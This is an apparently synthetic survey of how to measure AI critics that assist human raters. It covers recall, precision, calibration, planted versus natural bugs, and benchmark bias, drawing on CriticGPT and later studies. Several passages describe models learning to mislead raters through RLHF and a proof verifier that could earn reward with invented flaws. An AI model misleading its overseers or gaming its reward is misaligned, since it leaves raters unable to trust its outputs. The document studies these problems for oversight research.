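# Measuring how reliable AI critics are when they help people evaluate AI outputs

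## What a critic is and how its reliability is described in numbers

A critic is an AI model that reads a question and an answer and writes comments pointing out errors in the answer. The answer usually comes from another model, sometimes a copy of the same one. The comments go to a rater, a person who judges the answer, for instance by deciding whether a program works or which of two replies is better. Developers of language models depend on such judgements, for example in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. In RLHF, raters compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, so training can reward errors that raters overlook.

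A critic can help raters notice more, but it can also miss a real error or report one that does not exist. A false report may lead a rater to reject a good answer. Researchers measure both kinds of mistake, as well as how well a critic's stated confidence separates its true comments from its false ones.

### Why raters miss errors

Most raters have limited time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced readers three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right. The readers could see a model's choice and its argument. They chose wrongly in 41% to 43% of cases, where random guessing would give 50%. Computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run the code, but they still misjudged 31% of the programs. In a pilot, these students had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per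 program and had avoided complicated inputs. All these figures are from before the models were trained with RLHF, and the models were small even for 2024. Better models do not make the job easier, because the mistakes that remain become more subtle, as OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) points out.

Apart from the problem of time, people tend to trust fluent, well-structured answers. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to fill in an answer's gaps and smooth over its contradictions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who read a model's reasoning caught omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the conclusion than on whether they had found an error in the reasoning.

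Raters may also be only weakly committed to their judgements. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI responses, and the experimenters then secretly swapped some of the choices. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. If their commitment is this weak, a confident comment from a critic could plausibly move raters towards the better response or away from it, which is one reason to measure how often the critic is right.

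### What goes into a critic and what comes out

The basic design dates from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on several separate tasks. Given a question and an answer, the model could state whether the answer contained a flaw ("critiqueability") or write a critique of the answer. Given a critique as well, it could state whether that critique was valid and helpful. The model had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect, so the existence of a critique was not evidence that the answer had a flaw.

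Newer critics often give findings, an overall verdict and confidence scores together. In the format from OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025), each finding has a title, an explanation, a location in the code and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The overall verdict is either "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect" and has its own confidence score.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, print a short example from CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution converted both locations to absolute paths and then made this check:

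```
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
```

CriticGPT's critique was that comparing the opening characters of two paths is insecure. This is correct because the path `/safedir_private/keys.txt` begins with `/safedir` and therefore passes the check, although the file is in a different folder.

Further down, the solution opens the file in read-only mode. CriticGPT commented that this ignores uses that need to write to the file, and that it could create "unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions". Nobody had asked for write access, and read-only mode is the safer choice. The comment about other uses is at best a nitpick, a true complaint too minor to matter to the judgement. Nothing in the code supports the suggestion of a vulnerability. McAleese and colleagues note that the critic overstated the severity of some issues here.

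A rater who sees both comments has to work out which one to act on. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", which is evidence that lets someone check the claim, such as a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction. A critique is valid if a verifier upholds it within a fixed budget of effort. The path to `keys.txt` is a witness, while the comment on read-only mode comes with none.

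Even specialists make mistakes when they check an AI's judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and the experimenters had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

### Recall, precision and the false alarm rate

The simplest thing to score is the critic's verdict that an answer is flawed or sound. Either verdict can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. "Positive" here means the critic flagged the answer as flawed.

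| | The answer is flawed | The answer is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The critic flags it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP), a false alarm |
| The critic does not flag it | false negative (FN), a missed error | true negative (TN) |

Four ratios follow from the counts.

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{base rate}=\frac{TP+FN}{TP+FP+FN+TN}$$

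Recall is the share of flawed answers that the critic flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. The base rate is the share of all answers that contain an error. Papers use different terms for these measures, and some terms conflict. Wen and colleagues, for example, use "false positive" for a wrong answer that a rater accepts as correct, which is nearly the reverse of a critic's false positive.

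Recall means little without the false alarm rate, because a critic that flags every answer has a recall of 100%. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) altered one figure in some sets of company accounts and asked language models whether each set was numerically consistent. Nine of the fourteen complete runs flagged between 95% and 100% of the unaltered accounts, so a flag from one of those runs was almost no evidence that the accounts had been altered, however many altered accounts the run caught.

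### Why the base rate matters

Recall and precision are easy to confuse. A recall of 80% means that the critic flags 80% of flawed answers. It does not mean that a flagged answer has an 80% chance of being flawed. That second figure is precision, and it depends on how common errors are:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{recall}\times b}{\text{recall}\times b+\text{false alarm rate}\times(1-b)}$$

where *b* is the base rate. Take a critic with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and give it 1,000 answers to review.

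| Base rate | Flawed answers | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

The critic is the same in every row, but the share of flawed answers differs, so a flagged answer can be anything from almost certainly flawed to probably fine. This critic flags a flawed answer eight times as often as a sound one, so a flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by eight. Even odds become 8 to 1, but at a base rate of 5%, where the odds start at 1 to 19, they rise only to 8 to 19. To keep its 89% precision at that base rate, the critic would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5% without losing any recall.

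A critic's precision is therefore higher on a benchmark where half the answers contain errors than it would be where errors are rare. Such benchmarks are common because, at a base rate of 5%, a tester has to collect twenty answers to get one with an error. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested systems that look for fabricated or garbled references in scientific papers, on sets where 54% to 62% of the references were bad. GPT-5.1, without tools, caught 84% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 41% of the valid ones, which gives a precision of about 71% on the benchmark. If only 2% of the references were bad, the same two rates would give a precision of 4%, or 24 false alarms for each bad reference caught.

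Whether a summary score reveals the problem depends on how it is defined. F1 normally means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the critic in the table, it falls from 84% at a base rate of 50% to 43% at a base rate of 5%. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) also reports an "F1" for critics, but defines it as the harmonic mean of the accuracy on sound answers and the accuracy on flawed ones. The same critic scores 85% on that measure at every base rate. Both definitions are legitimate, but only the usual F1 reflects how the flags will look to a rater, and only if the test has a realistic share of errors.

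### Scoring verdicts and scoring claims

A critic can reach a correct verdict while making flawed claims about specific parts of the answer, and a rater who reads the critique sees those claims. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that compare two responses, explain what is wrong with them and name the better one. Across several strong models, 20% to 30% of the correct choices came with a flawed critique. A model can pick the better of two responses by luck. The researchers saw hardly any such mismatch in mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely. They counted a critique as flawed when it did not match the main points of a human critique, so some of these critiques may have raised valid points that the human left out.

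A critic can also reach the wrong verdict from true claims. It may make three true but trivial complaints about a sound answer and conclude that the answer is flawed. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) deals with a related problem by rating each critique's strength separately from its correctness, which is the proportion of the critique that is correct. Adding a clearly wrong claim to a good critique typically lowers its correctness but doesn't change its strength. Panda's benchmark separates detecting an inconsistency, locating it and explaining it for much the same reason.

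When the unit is a claim, precision is the share of the critic's error claims that are true, and recall is the share of the real errors that it points out. The false alarm rate is harder to calculate because it requires a count of true negatives, and nobody can list all the errors that a critic could have invented but did not. Researchers therefore count false claims per answer, or the share of critiques that contain at least one, which McAleese and colleagues' rating form records. The choice of measure matters for long critiques. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, a critique with five claims has a 41% chance of containing at least one false one.

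Claim-level precision and recall are also often measured on different material. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a critic on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in AI research papers. To measure precision, they checked all 316 claims the critic made across 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They could not measure recall on those papers because nobody knows how many mistakes they contain. Instead, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the critic caught 60.0%. Although both figures are sound, the 60 published papers were selected from those in which the critic had already flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake.

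Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system found 71 of the errors and made 512 comments in total. The papers already had faults of their own, so a comment that matches no planted error may still be true. Litvak did not have experts check those comments, so the test measures recall but not precision.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one claim and whether it is true. CriticGPT's remark on read-only mode is a single comment, but it contains both a nitpick and a false alarm. Claims usually need a judge, even when an answer key can settle the verdict. *Stepwise Think-Critique* checks verdicts on final answers against known solutions, but for lack of human labels it uses another language model to grade comments on the steps in between. Human labels would still leave some doubt. *Agreeing on the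 Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared human reviewers and models on 179 pieces of reasoning in eleven languages, and found agreement on the answer but not on the reason. Claim scores reflect what a rater reads more closely than verdict scores do, but they are also noisier.

### Calibration and discrimination

Raters cannot check everything, so it helps to know which of a critic's comments are least reliable. Confidence scores can help with this, and critics produce them in several ways. In OpenAI's code review format, the model writes its confidence as a number. Saunders and colleagues divided the probability the model gave to "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

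Calibration is how closely a critic's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims to which a well-calibrated critic assigns 70% confidence, about 70% are true. To measure calibration over *N* claims, let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the critic's confidence that claim *i* is true, and let *y*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the claims into bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin *m* by its number of claims *n*<sub>m</sub>:

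$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share true}_m-\text{average confidence}_m\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Kim and colleagues treat values below 0.05 as excellent and values above 0.2 as unreliable. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and truth, and lower is better:

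$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A critic that puts 50% on everything scores 0.25.

Discrimination is a separate property: how well the scores rank true claims above false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For verdicts, that curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as one lowers the confidence required for a flag. The area has a simpler meaning. For claims, it is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

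$$\text{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{true}}>p_{\text{false}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{true}}=p_{\text{false}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Three imaginary critics show how much calibration and discrimination can differ. Each makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true.

| Confidence that the critic attaches | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to every claim | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
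| 95% to 80 claims, 76 of them true; 20% to the other 20, 4 of them true | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
| 99% to those same 80 claims; 90% to the other 20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.875 |

The critic that attaches 80% to everything is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help tell good claims from bad. A rater with time to check twenty comments could do no better than pick them at random, and would find four false ones on average. With the critic in the middle row, the rater would check the twenty low-confidence comments and find sixteen. The critic in the last row ranks its claims just as well, but a rater who took its "90%" literally would be wrong four times out of five. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, which makes it convenient for comparing critics with a single number but poor for diagnosing their faults. The first and last critics get almost the same score, the first because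 it doesn't separate good claims from bad and the last because it is badly calibrated.

Real tools also show that a critic can be better calibrated while catching fewer errors. One baseline in Kim and colleagues' test only looks up each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. It caught 22% of the bad references and had a calibration error of 0.08, while GPT-5.4 caught 77% and had a calibration error of 0.20.

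Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose the critic with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate attaches a confidence of 89% to every flag. If half the answers in a test set are flawed, 89% of its flags are right and that confidence is perfectly calibrated. If only 5% are flawed, 30% of its flags are right, so the same critic is now far too confident. AUROC for verdicts does not shift with the base rate in this way. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier work showing that summaries based on precision depend on the base rate in a way that ROC summaries do not. AUROC is therefore a fair way to compare critics across test sets whose errors are equally hard to spot, but it does not show how far a rater should trust a given flag.

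### Four views on what to measure

Researchers differ over which material and which outcome these numbers should describe. McAleese and colleagues argue for planted errors, because a judge with a record of each error can immediately see whether a critique has found it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) emphasise natural errors, which arise in ordinary use, because using a critic on real code provides signals that offline grading cannot. Jain and colleagues measure how accurate raters become with AI help, since raters can ignore true comments or be misled by false ones. A fourth view, based on Wen and colleagues' experiments, is that the decisive test uses misleading outputs, which are wrong answers written or optimised to look right to whoever checks them.

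## The case for planting known errors

To measure recall, a tester needs a list of the errors in an answer, and for most answers nobody has one. The tester can check the comments a critic writes, but checking what it missed is much harder, because a critic that makes no comments may have missed several errors or may have read a perfect answer. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests code reviewers on changes with known defects. It found that 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's code reviewer, were useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects. Someone who graded only the comments would have thought it was a good reviewer.

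One way to get a list of known errors is to have a person insert them into answers and record what they are. Saunders and colleagues used deliberately flawed summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues worked out a full procedure for code two years later. McAleese and colleagues saw several problems with collecting critiques of unaltered answers. Style affects which critique raters prefer, so a critic can look better than it is. Raters may struggle to verify an obscure claim, or fail to notice an important error that the critique also missed. Many answers contain no severe error, and critiques of those are less useful for training a critic. A ready-made collection of bugs would avoid some of these problems, but its code would look less like the code that language models write.

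### The tampering procedure

McAleese and colleagues started with ChatGPT's answers to real programming requests and kept those that were at least half Python. Contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's outputs then did the next stage, which the researchers call "tampering".

1. The contractor edits the code so that it contains a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug in writing, as if they had caught it in a code review.
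3. The contractor runs a critic on the altered code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. The contractor rates four critiques of the altered code side by side. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions.

OpenAI did not strictly enforce the third step, but the step still made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the research team and the critics. The company also replaced the critic twice during the project, so some bugs had to get past ChatGPT and others past an early CriticGPT. Contractors tended to rate their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did. In the final evaluation, nobody rated a critique they had written.

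Most of CriticGPT's training data came from this procedure, and the researchers held back some of the tampered code for testing. Critics they trained without any tampered code did much worse, both on inserted bugs and on bugs that people had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers, although GPT-4 rather than human raters scored that comparison.

### Critique-bug inclusion

The main score is "critique-bug inclusion". Raters see a description of the planted bug and rate whether the critique pointed it out, from 1 (definitely missed) through 4 (unsure) to 7 (definitely included). If the code contains several planted bugs, they rate each one separately. Other questions on the form cover severe problems that the critique missed, nitpicks, invented problems, conciseness and overall quality.

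Critique-bug inclusion is similar to recall, but raters can give intermediate scores when they are unsure whether a vague comment counts. The scores are only ranks, so an average of 4 could mean that raters were unsure about every bug, or that the critic clearly caught half and clearly missed the rest. McAleese and colleagues therefore compare critiques of the same code and count how often one scores higher than the other. Raters are also more consistent within these comparisons than across tasks.

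Two raters agreed much more often about whether a critique included a particular bug (critique-bug inclusion) than about other questions, such as whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Raters often disagreed about which critique was better when they were judging critiques of ordinary code that had received low ratings. They agreed significantly more when the code had an inserted bug and came with a description of it. This is good evidence for giving raters a description of the bug, but weaker evidence for planting bugs, because the ordinary code came without a carefully written description, and someone can also write one for a natural bug once they have found it.

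A known bug lets researchers test people and models on the same code. The contractors who reviewed code for the study had a median of five years' self-reported experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. ChatGPT had no special training on tampered code, so such training cannot fully explain why the models did better.

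McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of some bugs. They think some people could surely beat these models. The first explanation also points to a weakness of the measure, which, like any recall score, favours a critic that makes more claims.

### Checking for giveaways

A planted bug can be easy to spot because of signs that the code was edited. Contractors might name variables differently from ChatGPT, or leave a comment that no longer fits the line below it. A critic could then learn to object to edited lines without understanding what is wrong with them.

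To look for such traces, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Half of the test examples had been tampered with, so guessing would be right half the time. Small classifiers struggled, and performance improved smoothly with size. A small classifier could have detected a crude giveaway, so there probably wasn't one. The larger classifiers' success is harder to interpret, because they may have recognised the bugs themselves rather than traces of tampering. The researchers also looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. The critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of these cases, apparently without relying on any trace the classifier had learned to use.

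People can do a similar check. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), experts looked at 24 software performance problems without knowing which were planted and which had occurred naturally. The planted ones showed no obvious signs of being artificial. But with only 24 cases, someone guessing can easily score anywhere from 30% to 70%, so a check this small can miss fairly strong clues.

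### Choosing bugs that a critic misses

The rule that a critic must miss each bug at least once in three attempts makes the test harder, but it also changes what recall means. A critic's output varies from run to run. If it catches a given bug with probability *q*, it catches it three times in a row with probability *q*³, so the bug survives the rule with probability 1 − *q*³. Over all the candidate bugs, the critic's expected recall on the survivors is

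$$\text{recall on surviving bugs}=\frac{\sum_i q_i\,(1-q_i^3)}{\sum_i (1-q_i^3)}$$

Suppose contractors write 200 bugs. The critic catches 100 of them 95% of the time and the other 100 half the time, so its recall on the whole set is 72.5%. If the contractors keep only the bugs that the critic misses at least once in three tries, about 14 of the easy bugs and about 88 of the hard ones remain. The critic's recall on a new attempt at those bugs is 56%.

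A second critic might also have a recall of 72.5% on the whole set but have different weaknesses, so that the bugs the first critic finds hard are no harder than average for the second. Its recall on the survivors would still be 72.5%. The test would then put the two critics 16 points apart even though they are equally good.

The tester also has to run the critic again after the selection. If a critic catches each bug 80% of the time, its three original attempts will show a recall of only 59% on the surviving bugs, because the rule has removed every bug the critic caught all three times. New attempts will show the correct 80%.

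In the study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors chose some bugs to get past ChatGPT and some to get past an early version of CriticGPT. This put the models at a disadvantage against the human reviewers, who still caught fewer bugs. It also makes the comparison between ChatGPT and CriticGPT less clear.

The same problem has appeared in other kinds of test. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues took four standard tests of language understanding and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model. They repeated this with 18 models. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the one used for filtering, and the order of the other models changed too. The filtering also left a disproportionate share of questions whose answers human annotators had disagreed about.

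*CoverBench* (2024), a test of fact-checking, avoided selecting examples that a model got wrong because doing so also raises the share of wrongly labelled examples. A planted bug is wrongly labelled if the edit turns out to be harmless. A good critic reports nothing, so the edit counts as a missed bug and always survives the selection. If 5% of the edits were harmless and the rest were like the 200 bugs above, harmless edits would make up about 9% of the survivors.

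Testers who keep only the errors that a critic misses can limit the resulting bias by using a critic that is not in the comparison. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, took a similar approach. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each plant errors that undermine a central claim of a machine learning paper, then discarded any error that the same model could find again. GPT-5 found just over half of its own errors at this stage. The final test had 713 errors, and the ranking excluded each model's results on errors it had planted. GPT-5 came first, finding 39.1% of all the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper.

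Being tested on errors left over from its own selection seems to have put GPT-5 at only a small disadvantage. It found 31% of the surviving errors that it had planted itself, still more than any other model. The selection may have been fairly loose, because each model had only one attempt at that stage and the final test used a different file format and more lenient scoring.

### How many planted errors are enough

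Even a perfectly fair set of errors is only a sample. If a critic catches a share *r* of *n* independent errors, the 95% interval around its recall is approximately

$$r\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

If a critic catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is plus or minus 7.8 points, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. This range narrows slowly as more errors are planted.

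| Planted errors | 95% interval around a recall of 80% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 11.1 points |
| 100 | ± 7.8 points |
| 400 | ± 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 points |

Many published tests are at the small end of this range. Bianchi and colleagues' critic caught 60.0% of 90 planted errors, which gives an interval of about 10 points either way. Errors in the same paper may also be easy or hard to catch for the same reasons, in which case 90 errors in five papers give less information than 90 errors in 90 papers.

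When two critics review the same errors, only the errors that one catches and the other misses can show which critic is better. Suppose one critic catches 80 of 100 errors and another catches 75. If the first caught 15 that the second missed, and the second caught 10 that the first missed, the five-error lead could easily be luck. Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few errors in the test on psychology papers, where GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 errors with extended reasoning and 66 without.

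### Errors planted by models

Large tests are expensive if people have to write every bug. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to do the tampering instead. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) did this for code, training a model on 10,310 pairs of correct and buggy programs written by people so that its bugs would resemble typical human mistakes. The model produced 12,629 buggy programs. The benchmark tests whether models can repair these programs, but if a critic were tested on a set this size, the sampling error of its recall would be below one percentage point.

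In mathematics, researchers can also plant errors that should lose a known number of points. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) first made 48 flawed solutions by hand. They added errors to correct proofs, aiming to lose a chosen number of points under the marking schemes of MathArena, a project that tests language models on competition mathematics. They then automated the process with TROJAN, in which a model plants the errors, criticises its own work and revises it until the proof seems to deserve the intended grade. When experts audited 50 of these proofs, their grade matched the intended one exactly in 67% of cases and was within one point of it in 83%. The rest would be unreliable as an answer key for a grader.

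*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) plants errors in proofs from a theorem prover, a program whose proofs are correct by construction. Because the proofs had no errors before, a critic that reports an error in a step unrelated to the planted one is raising a false alarm. The same test can therefore measure both recall and precision. This is seldom possible with ordinary code and scientific papers, which may have faults of their own.

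The most detailed recent test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), used 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Models planted 357 errors across three altered copies of each preprint, with up to four errors per copy, and the researchers kept a clean copy to check for false alarms. The errors were wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, misrepresented citations and general faults such as a contradiction between the abstract and the main text. Each was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a small change in the second decimal place, and a blatant one a set of percentages that adds up to more than 100. Three models from different companies judged whether each AI review had found each planted error, and all three agreed on 93.5% of the first-round decisions.

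Skepthical, the researchers' own reviewer, did best on the astrophysics papers, catching 70.6% of the errors (± 6.2 points). GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on the machine learning papers, catching 81.1% (± 5.3 points), but its lead over Skepthical was small enough to be due to chance. Because the type of each planted error is known, the results also show which types each system tends to miss. These are the figures for astrophysics, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both given the detailed instructions.

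| Type of error | Skepthical | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 46.7% | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Numbers | 80.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 73.8% | 75.6% | 71.4% |
| General | 82.2% | 72.7% | 55.6% |

Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, according to its run logs. Skepthical has to read them, which probably explains much of its lead on citations. Each figure in the table is based on about 45 errors, so differences of a few points mean little.

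With a shared list of errors, researchers can also see whether critics miss the same ones. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best configuration caught 71.6%, while six models together caught 83.3%. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. For each of the seven they missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper, such as the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a similar benefit from a second model on 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. However, the records of the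 same-model reviews are incomplete, and two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair.

Models asked to plant errors do not always plant real ones. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors at all. If that sample is typical, a flawless critic would score between 82.5% and 95%, depending on how many of the ambiguous cases are real errors. In Xi and colleagues' work, human annotators judged 110 of 118 planted errors valid, a higher share.

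The more serious worry is that models may plant the kinds of errors that other models easily notice. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could inflate recall, and their check of whether the errors were real cannot rule it out. Simple mechanical edits carry a similar risk. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), the reviewers of chip designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones.

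## The case for scoring critics on errors that occurred naturally

Developers want critics to catch the mistakes that models make in ordinary use, so the most direct test is to show a critic those mistakes. A set of planted errors contains whatever the planters thought of and managed to insert. The mix matters because a critic's recall is an average over different kinds of error:

$$\text{recall}=\sum_k w_k\,r_k$$

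Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of errors that are of kind *k*, and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the critic's recall on that kind. Suppose a critic catches 90% of calculation errors but 30% of misreadings of the request. If the planted errors are 80% calculation errors and 20% misreadings, the critic's recall on the test is 78%. If the errors that models make naturally are 40% calculation errors and 60% misreadings, its recall in use is 54%. Planting more errors in the same proportions would make the estimate of 78% more precise, but would not bring it closer to 54%.

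Training can widen this gap. CriticGPT trained mostly on code with planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among those bugs.

A test set of natural errors is also easy to keep up to date. When a new model comes out, a tester can collect its answers and check them against an answer key or a test suite. Errors enter the test without anyone having to notice them first, and the tester can use the correct answers to measure how often the critic raises false alarms.

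To score a critic on naturally occurring errors, testers need answers that an answer key, a test suite or experts have independently judged correct or incorrect. A key or test suite usually shows that an answer is wrong but not why, and critiques are mostly about why. Testers have handled this by scoring only the critic's verdict on whether the answer is correct, by paying experts to mark the error, or by checking whether a correction based on the critique is correct.

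### Checking the verdict

For *CriticBench*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) collected answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several sizes of two open models, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, gave to reasoning questions. About 48% of the answers were right. A critic analyses each answer and judges whether it is right, and the critic's score is the F1 of these verdicts.

The benchmark reports an F1 of 50.80% for random guessing. A coin flip would get that score if "positive" means a wrong answer, with a recall of 50% and a precision of about 52%. On the same definition, a critic that called every answer wrong would score 68%. A critic's F1 therefore has to be well above the guessing baseline to show that the critic can tell wrong answers from right ones.

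A larger problem is that a critic can get full credit for a right verdict with an invented reason. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticised solutions to *CriticBench*'s mathematics problems, and graduate students in science and engineering then read the critiques. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all critiques combined a right verdict with a poor analysis, so about a third of the right verdicts came with faulty reasoning. Some of these critiques rejected a wrong solution without finding its actual error. Others approved a right solution while claiming that one of its steps was wrong.

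Tang and colleagues also counted 14.6% of the critiques as "high-quality" despite a wrong verdict, but this figure means less than it seems to because the students marked such critiques as poor only if the analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that consistently defended a wrong solution was still counted as high-quality.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found very few cases in mathematics where a right choice came with a flawed critique. The rate evidently depends on the problems, the critic and what counts as a flawed critique, so a correction factor from one test can't safely be applied to another.

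### A second check on the reasons

Scoring by verdict does more damage in training, because the critic can learn to exploit it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. It lists the problems in a proof and then gives a score *s′* of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Experts had already given each training proof a score *s*, and the verifier's reward was

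$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

This reward does not depend on the list of problems. A verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score would earn the full reward even if it had made up every problem it listed.

Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, "meta-verification". Experts read a sample of the verifier's analyses and graded whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade:

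$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

The format term is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A correct score with invented reasons now gets little or no credit.

After this training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. A test of the verdicts alone would have shown no improvement. However, the meta-verifier assigned the 0.85 and 0.96, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it. Some of the gain may have come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rewards rather than from inventing fewer flaws. Blind expert grading of analyses from before and after training would show how much.

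The second check also covers only the problems that the verifier reports, so it raises precision but cannot reveal a flaw that the verifier missed. Shao and colleagues deal with missed flaws by running the verifier many times on the same proof, which raises the chance that at least one run finds the flaw.

### Checking whether the critic found the right error

To score the reasons directly, a tester needs to know what is wrong with each answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets built for this purpose. Each item has a question, a long worked solution and an expert's judgement of that solution. Most of the flawed solutions also have a note that locates or describes the error.

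For the medical set, language models wrote solutions to exam questions and clinicians annotated them. For the science set, experts wrote flawed solutions to graduate-level questions. The mathematics set contains correct and flawed solutions generated by models, and the coding set contains models' arguments that programs are correct or incorrect. For the fifth set, experts judged every sentence of solutions to problems about US law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. A sentence counts only if a majority of its annotators agreed on whether it was correct.

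The errors in the medical set are all natural, arising from the limits of the models that wrote the solutions, but some of the other sets contain flaws that experts wrote or that models introduced on request. The medical set is therefore the most relevant for scoring critics on natural errors.

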